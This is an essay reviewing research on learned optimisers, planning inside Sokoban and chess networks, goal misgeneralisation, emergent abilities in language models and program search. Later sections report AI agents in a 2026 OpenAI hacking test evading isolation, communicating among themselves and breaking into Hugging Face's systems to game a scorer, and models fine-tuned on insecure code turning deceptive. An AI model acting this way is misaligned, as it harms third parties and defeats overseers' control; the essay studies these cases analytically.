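Neural networks can learn to plan even when nobody has programmed them to. Researchers have found plans inside networks that play chess and others that solve a box-pushing puzzle. These networks are a practical test of the idea that training could accidentally produce a learned optimiser, which might then become general. They learned to plan, but none learned to do anything outside its own game.

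### When training should favour an internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

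The training procedure is called the base optimiser, and the score it optimises is called the base objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the objective of a learned optimiser, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so they argued from theory. Training can tune a network's reaction to each kind of situation, or it can build a procedure that works out a reaction when the situation comes up. In their toy model, the total optimisation applied to each situation is

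(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Here *P* is the optimisation pressure that training applies, measured in halvings of the number of candidates. It grows roughly with the number of training steps. *N* is the number of situations that each need a different response. The network's own search adds *x* halvings in every situation, and building a search that strong uses up *f*(*x*) of *P*. In this model, training settles on the *x* that gives the largest total.

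Without an internal search the total is *P*/*N*, so a search is worth building whenever *f*(*x*) is less than *N* × *x*. Suppose that a search through a million options, which is about 20 halvings (*x*), takes 1,000 halvings of training to build (*f*(*x*)). The search isn't worth building for ten situations, because 10 × 20 is 200, but it is for a thousand, because 1,000 × 20 is 20,000.

*P* does not appear in this condition. A training run needs at least 1,000 halvings to build the search, but beyond that, more training doesn't change whether the search is worth having. With a thousand situations and 5,000 halvings of training, the total is 5 without the search and 24 with it. With a thousand times as much training, the totals are 5,000 and 5,019. The model is crude, since tuning for one situation usually helps with similar ones, but it suggests that the variety of the task matters more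 than the length of training.

Compute at run time has a more direct effect, because running time limits how much a network can search. A penalty on running time pushes training towards precomputed responses rather than search, much as the speed prior favours fast programs. Memory helps a network to search by letting it store intermediate results and continue a calculation over many steps. A developer with more compute can drop the penalty and run the network for longer, and both make a learned optimiser more likely.

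A search procedure can also be shorter than a list of answers. A procedure for solving any maze takes much less space than turn-by-turn directions through one enormous maze. If training favours simple solutions, training on that one maze might therefore produce a general maze-solver. A limit on the network's size also favours compact solutions. More compute usually means a bigger network, which has room for both more memorised answers and more complicated procedures, so it could make learned search either more or less likely.

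Training also has to produce the search algorithm through small changes that each improve the score, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve it at all. Longer training gives more chances to get past this obstacle but doesn't guarantee it. Finally, developers can write a search by hand and attach it to the network, as they do in the best chess and Go programs. Learning its own search would then improve the network's play less, and giving the hand-written search more compute should reduce that improvement further.

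### A network that plans where to push boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game and a search procedure that uses it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built neither into their recurrent network, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained it by rewarding it for getting boxes onto targets.

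After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, while a rival design with built-in planning solved 84 per cent. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. The performance of a smaller version that used about a third of the computation fell by 18.5 per cent.

The researchers also made the network wait for up to ten moves before it started. Waiting gave the network no new information about the puzzle, but it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. One would expect this of a system that plans, because it can use the extra time to improve its plan. Conventional search still did better given enough time. On the hardest levels, the researchers' best network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes, while a hand-written tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per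 cent in ten hours.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of a network of the same design. They used probes, which are very simple classifiers that each predict one fact from that activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle.

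Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of the three layers they altered, compared with an average of 28 to 34 per cent for random alterations of similar size. Redirecting a box instead of the player worked in 56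 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations, so the plans help to determine what the network does.

The network studied by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had only 1.29 million adjustable numbers. A probe could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The player also often walked in circles before making a move that it couldn't undo, and the network's plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Nobody had told the network to do this, and every step slightly reduced its reward. Training apparently produced this habit because the extra computing time gained the network more reward than the extra steps lost.

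This is a small, real case of a system getting more compute for itself because doing so improves its score. It is harmless because walking in circles is the only way this network can get more compute. Six extra steps of computing time at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but beyond sixteen steps the rate fell slightly.

It is less clear that the network is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scores several plans and picks the best, although they had low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, traced how the plans form. The network keeps internal maps of the grid, and many of them store the directions the boxes and the player will move. Erasing what 59 of these maps had stored from earlier moves cut the success rate by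 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent.

Small groups of connections extend each route by one square at a time. When a route meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. When routes conflict, the one with the strongest activity suppresses the others. The network chooses between pieces of routes, but nobody has found it computing a score for a whole plan, so one could reasonably call it a planner without calling it an optimiser.

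### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead without the tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and picks a move after a single pass through 15 layers. The researchers tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not, since those were the most likely to require looking ahead.

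The researchers' main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly different position, for example one with a piece missing. They copied the internal activity for a single square from the second run into the first. If this changed the network's choice of move, the activity for that square held information the network had been using.

Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had a large effect. When this was done in a middle layer, the probability of the correct first move fell from 50 per cent to 13 per cent on average. Leaving aside the changed square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons, patching the most influential other square lowered it only to about 37 per cent. A simple probe also identified the player's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per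 cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings.

The network had trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela. Training rewarded it for predicting in one pass what a much longer search would find. This may explain why it learned to look ahead even though Leela already had a hand-written search. Using more compute for the hand-written search would give such a network better play to imitate, and might encourage internal look-ahead instead of replacing it.

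Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

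Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move after an earlier layer, but its final choice was wrong, even though the look-ahead was working normally. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and later layers tended to replace it with a quieter move. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

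Finding a search inside a network therefore doesn't show that the search controls the network. This weakens the worry that a learned optimiser would automatically take control of the network. It also makes testing harder, because a network may solve a problem internally and still give the wrong answer, so a test of its answers can underestimate what it can do.

### A plan with the wrong destination

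A network can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded for exactly what its designers want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

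The network had two parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated future reward, and they had learned different goals. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chose moves behaved as if its goal were to keep going right.

More training on the same levels, or on more levels like them, would not correct this, because running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward in all of them. Longer training could still make the character better at reaching the wrong place, so extra compute may increase the harm if going there is dangerous.

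Varying the training levels helps much more. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reported success with a method that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there. The first two remedies require somebody to realise beforehand that the coin's position matters, and the third requires access to the new levels.

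Hubinger and colleagues say a learned optimiser might also pursue a substitute goal because doing so saves computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. A network with more computing time has less need for such shortcuts, so in this respect more compute makes the intended goal more likely.

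Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a search inside the network. Langosco and colleagues say that it can happen without a learned optimiser and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. A fixed tendency to run right would explain their results. This is a serious objection to treating internal search as the main danger, since inspectors who found no search in a network might wrongly conclude that it was safe. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue an unsafe objective consistently.

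Search could still make a wrong goal more harmful. A character with a habit of running right gets stuck at obstacles its habits don't cover, while one that plans may find a way round them. The objection applies mainly to the claim about harm, because a habit of running right can do damage but gives a network no obvious way to become general.

### What a Go board cannot teach

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any earlier Go program. Epoch AI estimates that its training used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as the training of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

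This comparison shows that a very large amount of training compute doesn't by itself make a system general. It wasn't controlled, because the two networks had different designs, and AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play the games it learned from, while GPT-3 learned from text people had already written. The planning networks are further evidence of this, since training gave them a new internal ability and they remained as specialised as before.

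AlphaGo Zero's training data came entirely from the rules of Go and the moves it tried. A short program could generate every possible game, and none of those games contains a fact about chemistry or a word of French, so playing a thousand times as many would not have taught it either subject. The network's input was a record of stones on a board, and its output was a choice among 361 points or a pass, and an estimate of who would win. If training had produced a network that could also reason about people, that ability would not have increased its reward and would have used capacity that could have gone to Go.

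Evidence from inside the networks suggests that their planning is unlikely to be a general skill they could transfer to other tasks. In the Sokoban network, the connections that extend a plan encode how a push moves a box from one square to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these connections 1.4 times as strong, a network that had trained on grids of 10 by 10 squares solved a level of 40 by 40, but it was still planning how to push boxes.

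The chess network's look-ahead is similarly tied to chess. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. Blocking the relevant ones often made the network much less likely to choose the right move. These components would be of little use for planning a journey or running a factory.

The methods behind these systems are much more general than the systems themselves. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by one method, but its developers trained a separate network for each game. Networks with the Sokoban design also learned several other games, including a simplified Pac-Man, with a new training run each time. In all these cases, the generality came from people choosing what to train next.

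Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why variety favours planning, but learning to plan is a smaller step than becoming general. Go has too many positions for a network to memorise a good move for each. Looking ahead works in all of them because the same few rules apply. That kind of variety rewards better search within Go, but not learning a second subject.

These cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a network trained on many different subjects. Guez and colleagues did not know whether their approach would work in environments as complex as the real world, and Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic network could learn to plan in a generic environment. Hubinger and colleagues also thought learned optimisers were more likely when a task involves predicting people. People often search for ways to reach their goals, so a network that predicts them well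 may need machinery for reasoning about such searches, and could use the same machinery for searches of its own. AlphaGo Zero did not have to predict people, because it trained only against itself. Predicting the next word of a text is also a single task with a single score, but it involves predicting what people wrote about almost every subject.

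## Text predictors that became general systems

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), explaining that it had trained the network "simply to predict the next word" of web pages. Yet GPT-2 could answer questions about a passage, summarise articles and translate a little. Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, which used about as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, did these things much better and could also add small numbers. Among searches that engineers have run, this is the clearest case of optimising for one narrow score producing a wide range of abilities.

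### What a predictor has to learn

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Here *s*₁ is the first token, *s*₂ the second and so on, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network to make real text more probable. Engineers usually track the loss, which is the average of −log *p* for the tokens that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token that the model gave a 1 in 2 chance has a loss of one bit, and a token that it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance has a loss of about ten bits.

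Text records many activities, including cooking, legal argument and arithmetic. Suppose a web page contains the sum 247 + 386 = 633. A model that can predict only that a three-digit number follows the equals sign has a loss of about ten bits on the answer, while a model that can add has a loss of almost zero. But if such sums appear once in a million tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits. Learning a grammatical pattern that saves a tenth of a bit on every token lowers it 10,000 times as much. Models therefore tend to learn common patterns first. A larger network trained for longer can also learn skills that each lower the loss only slightly, and there are many of these.

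*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, gave a more formal version of this argument. Developers usually train a translation system by giving it French sentences and scoring its English translations. Predicting a document that contains a French sentence followed by its translation involves the same task, except that the score also covers the rest of the document. A perfect predictor of such documents would therefore also be a perfect translator. Radford and colleagues called this a slightly toy setting, because in practice the question is whether training gets anywhere near perfection. They guessed that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing. Their data contained many of these demonstrations, such as people quoting a French phrase and then explaining it in English.

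Lower loss doesn't require any particular skill, though. A model can lower its loss by improving at other things while staying bad at arithmetic, which adds only a little to the loss. The argument is therefore little help in predicting which abilities a given amount of compute will produce.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Radford and colleagues collected about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that met a minimum rating from other users. They trained four networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and called the largest GPT-2. In one test, the networks had to predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of it. Accuracy rose with size, from 46 per cent for the smallest network to 55, 60 and 63 per cent for the larger ones. The previous record was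 59 per cent. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four older systems without training on any of the more than 127,000 examples that those systems had used.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) then trained eight networks of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained each on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, with some from books and Wikipedia. The largest, GPT-3, used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much as the smallest. The table shows four of the eight, each with roughly ten to fourteen times the compute of the one above it. The last column shows how often people could tell the model's short news articles from human ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the figure for a deliberately bad model was 86 per cent.

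| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Readers who judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10^20 | 76% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10^21 | 62% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 55% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 52% |

Brown and colleagues did not adjust GPT-3's network for any of their tests. In the few-shot tests, they gave the model between 10 and 100 solved examples as text, followed by a new problem to complete. GPT-3 answered 71 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the best earlier system, which could look things up. It got 65 per cent of the word analogies from an American college entrance exam right, while applicants averaged 57 per cent. On a second set of factual questions, it scored 30 per cent, below the 37 per cent scored by a much smaller model with special training. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from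 another, it did little better than chance.

GPT-3 could have memorised some of these answers, but when the researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions, they found only 17. GPT-3 got 80 per cent of these additions right, and its mistakes included failing to carry a one.

It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks from its training, and Brown and colleagues left this open. They invented puzzles that people were unlikely to have written down, such as removing stray punctuation from between the letters of a word. GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of the punctuation puzzles without examples and about 67 per cent with them, which suggests it learned at least something from the examples. But it could hardly ever write a word backwards. Its tokens usually contain several letters, so its input did not show the spelling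 directly.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The loss of the GPT-3 family fell smoothly as compute grew, close to a trend that earlier researchers had found in smaller models. The GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved less smoothly. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and everything harder less than 10 per cent of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

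If they are right, a developer could enlarge a harmless system and get an ability that no earlier version had shown any sign of. In 2023, however, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers had measured performance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smoother metrics show steady and predictable improvement.

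Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. Four models, each ten times the size of the last, get single digits right 50, 70, 90 and 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, they get the whole answer right 0.1, 3, 35 and 82 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw only the whole answers would think that the third model had suddenly learned to calculate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the same point as a formula. Let a hidden score grow steadily with the model's scale *s*:

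*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If the test is scored only on whether *z* exceeds some threshold, the score jumps from 0 to 1 even though *z* changes continuously. GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic also looks abrupt partly because Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain why some abilities appear only past a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Like accuracy, both began to improve only once the training loss fell below a threshold. This suggests that training loss would be a better warning sign than the number of parameters, although someone would first have to find the threshold.

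*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment that trained small networks to add, changing only the random numbers at the start of each run. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. One run can therefore acquire a skill that another run of the same size lacks, so a developer who trains a single small model may miss the skill by chance.

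Sheng Lu and colleagues doubted that the abilities were new, and attributed them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treated the suddenness of their appearance as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly. For safety, the all-or-nothing measure is often what matters, because a break-in that fails at the last step does much less damage than one that succeeds. A finer measure would have given warning, but only of abilities that somebody had already thought to test.

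None of this research shows a specialised system becoming general in one step. The abilities in dispute are single skills, such as addition, in models already trained on text about almost everything.

### Whether the generality was an accident

OpenAI was trying to build general systems, so its text predictors aren't an example of engineers who wanted a narrow tool and got a general one. Radford and colleagues complained that existing systems were "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and blamed the habit of training each one on a single task. They collected text that was as varied as possible and trained a model to predict the next word, hoping it would learn many tasks.

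Some of the details did surprise GPT-2's designers. They had filtered foreign-language pages out of the training data to save capacity, and only about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000, slipped through. GPT-2 still learned to translate between French and English to some extent. The designers had tried to leave this ability out, but training produced it because even a little French text is easier to predict if one knows some French.

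The case also changes the estimate of how much compute a general system needs. GPT-3, released in 2020, used more than 17 orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra's figure for evolution. It was much less capable than a person, but the difference in compute is so large that evolution's total seems a poor guide to the minimum. Most of the reduction probably came from the data, because people had already written down their thinking and the network only had to learn to predict the text. A search that starts from amplifier layouts has no such text to learn from.

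Suppose the amplifier firm trains a next-token predictor on its own circuit files. More compute will make the model better at predicting circuit files, but it will never learn French from them. The firm may then add its engineers' notes, which explain why they rejected some designs, and later its manuals, customer emails and a few million web pages about electronics. Each addition improves the circuits a little, and the firm ends up with a fairly general model, although it only wanted better amplifiers. Something like the accidental route is therefore possible, but the variety of the data would matter at least as much as the compute. Few firms would take that route today, because starting from a general model that another company built on purpose is much cheaper.

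### Generality, bad goals and specialised products

A general system is not necessarily unfriendly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the usual argument for catastrophe into six premises. The first is that people will be able to build systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and their models show fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. Later premises concern whether faulty objectives would lead such systems to seek power, and whether people would fail to stop them.

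GPT-3 had breadth but very little of this. It continued a piece of text and stopped. Carlsmith's list does not require generality either, since the first property is only superiority at some set of powerful tasks. A specialised system for persuasion or hacking could have that, although it would be hard for a system to understand power over people without knowing a good deal about the world. Someone who accepts that text predictors became general therefore still has to assess most of Carlsmith's argument, which has six premises. In 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold and lead to catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent.

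Generality changes what happens when training goes wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained general language models on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. When the models were then asked about subjects unrelated to code, they gave harmful advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Those models learned to write the flawed code but didn't become hostile elsewhere. One explanation is that the first models learned to play a character who would secretly give a user insecure code.

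Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with other narrow data, including bad medical advice, and in much smaller models, so it doesn't depend on enormous amounts of compute. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a little further training on harmless examples largely reversed it, which means developers who notice the effect can reduce it. The models in Betley's experiments were also inconsistent and often gave normal answers, so the results don't show that they had acquired a stable goal. A model can also write that AIs should rule without planning to bring it about.

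Many products that companies sell as specialised are general models with some extra training of this kind. If the amplifier firm trains a program from scratch on circuits, a fault in the training data can only spoil circuits. If it instead trains a general model on a thousand layouts that somebody presented as sound while knowing they overheat, the model may become less honest with an engineer who asks about a contract or a medicine. A test that covers only amplifiers might find the bad layouts but would miss the dishonesty. People use the product for a specialised task, but the network can do more than that task, so arguments that a narrow system can do only narrow harm don't apply to it.

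### How results change with the compute allowed per attempt

By late 2026, the successors of GPT-3 write software, answer university-level questions and work on a problem for hours with little help. Developers still train them to predict text, then train them further by reinforcement learning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests such systems partly on their ability to break into computers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the results depend on how many tokens an agent (here, a language model that can also use tools, such as running programs) may use on each task.

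AISI measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours when it could use 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to fourteen. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only by agents that could use at least 10 million tokens. No model finished a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

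An agent can use the extra tokens to keep going after a mistake or to start over. Neither changes the network, so these gains come entirely from compute at run time. In a separate study of two simulated cyber-attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the operator. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, but roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size took roughly ten times as many tokens as the last.

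Extra compute helped much less on a test of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Unfortunately, hacking is such a task. Newer models also gained more from a large budget than older ones did, so the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute at run time depends on how capable training has already made the model.

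These results support part of the claim about harm, because the same model becomes a more capable attacker when it can compute for longer. But the models were instructed to attack, so the results don't measure how often a model would attack without being asked.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into one piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round these restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model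 about as large as its product GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study what the agents had done: Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their task.

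Errors in the test gave many agents an impossible task, so they could pass only by cheating. They already had a way to produce the right answer, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get round this check. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected.

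This is a case of a wrong objective, like the car that stopped on the slip road, but the agents' generality made it much worse. A specialised program that looks for flaws in software would have failed at an impossible task and stopped when its time ran out. These agents had read the published paper about the test and reasoned about how the scorer probably worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that the others could learn from. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

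Scale also contributed because a behaviour that would almost never appear among 100 agents can become nearly certain among tens of thousands, just as a larger search is more likely to find a rare exploit. In this incident the behaviour also spread, because once one agent had set up a way to communicate, others could use it even if they might never have set one up themselves. More than 50 had joined within a few hours.

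Nobody has repeated the test with fewer agents or a weaker model, so it is uncertain how much compute contributed. The model mainly responsible was no larger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI described it as highly persistent. Weak isolation and reduced safeguards also played a part. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

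METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The earlier incidents during training were outside their remit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version, although METR stated that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions.

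When Bostrom argued that a powerful search might act on the world before it had answered the question, he had no example of software doing so. The agents of July 2026 come close, since they broke into a company's systems to pass a test. But OpenAI had built them to act, given them tools and set them a task that consisted of breaking into software, so they didn't become agents by accident during a search.

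## Programs that search for better programs and learning methods

Language models became general by learning to predict text that people had written. A search over computer programs might find a general system without any such text, because every AI that can run on a computer is a program. Researchers have proposed searches for self-improving programs since the 1980s. Since 2020, several teams have run large searches for programs or for learning methods, which are procedures that turn data or experience into better performance. These searches test the claim that more computing power could accidentally create a general AI more directly than circuit design or Go can, because their search spaces can include systems that learn, and a system that learns can outscore one with a fixed set of answers.

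### Evolving a learning program from empty code

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search filled these parts from a list of 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The list left out calculus, so the search had to find a way to calculate how a network should change.

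The programs had to sort tiny photographs into two kinds, such as cats and lorries. Each program learned from labelled pictures and then classified new ones, and its score was its median accuracy over up to ten such tasks. At each step, the search picked ten programs at random, copied the best one with a random change and deleted the oldest program in the population. The search ran on 10,000 ordinary processor cores for five days. Each core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a run at full speed would test roughly 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 programs.

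Real and colleagues also measured how rare good programs are, which is the *p* of the toy search, but for a much easier target than a general AI. Even when they limited the search space to the operations and program length that a known solution needed, only one random program in ten million beat a standard method at fitting straight-line data. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random drawing, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. On data that did not follow a straight line, random drawing found no good programs.

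In another experiment, a search produced a learning method only when the tasks varied. The researchers used a fixed neural network to generate the correct answers and searched for a program that could reproduce them. When one network generated all the answers, the winning program had that network's numbers written into it. When they used many different networks, up to a hundred, no single set of numbers fitted them all, and the winning program contained backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each number in a network. The researchers had allowed only the operations such a program needs, which made the discovery much easier. Still, the result fits the theory of learned optimisers, in which the variety of the task matters more than the length of the search.

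With the full list of operations, the best program classified 84.1 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a simpler linear method. The program also beat both on three other collections of pictures, after people retuned its constants. Some evolved programs set an important constant using a calculation that happened to give a good value on the training tasks. Their accuracy could fall sharply on new data until somebody read the code and replaced the calculation.

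The best program also worked differently once learning had finished. While learning, it made predictions with its current weights, the numbers it was adjusting. During the test, the part that learned did not run, and the program used the sum of all its earlier weights instead. This resembles a well-known way of making predictions steadier, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, more than removing any other feature did. This difference between training and testing was harmless here, but nobody had asked for it, and the search kept it because it improved the program's score.

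The search method made a large difference. With 1,000 cores for five days, a plain version of the search did not beat an ordinary network in any of 30 runs. After the researchers made four improvements, it succeeded in 53 per cent of runs. One improvement added a second kind of picture. Two others saved time by skipping programs equivalent to earlier ones and abandoning weak programs early, so more compute would presumably have helped too.

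This search was very unlikely to produce a general AI, however long it ran. A program could have at most 87 instructions and 25 places in memory, and it could not contain loops or call other functions. The search also stopped any program that ran for more than four times as long as a plain neural network. Real and colleagues suggested adding loops or function calls to make deeper networks easier to find. This would also allow many programs that the original search could never return.

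### Training a network that learns new tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team searched the settings of a large neural network instead of writing code. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the resulting agent, AdA, which acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects follow rules that differ from task to task. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA receives a goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

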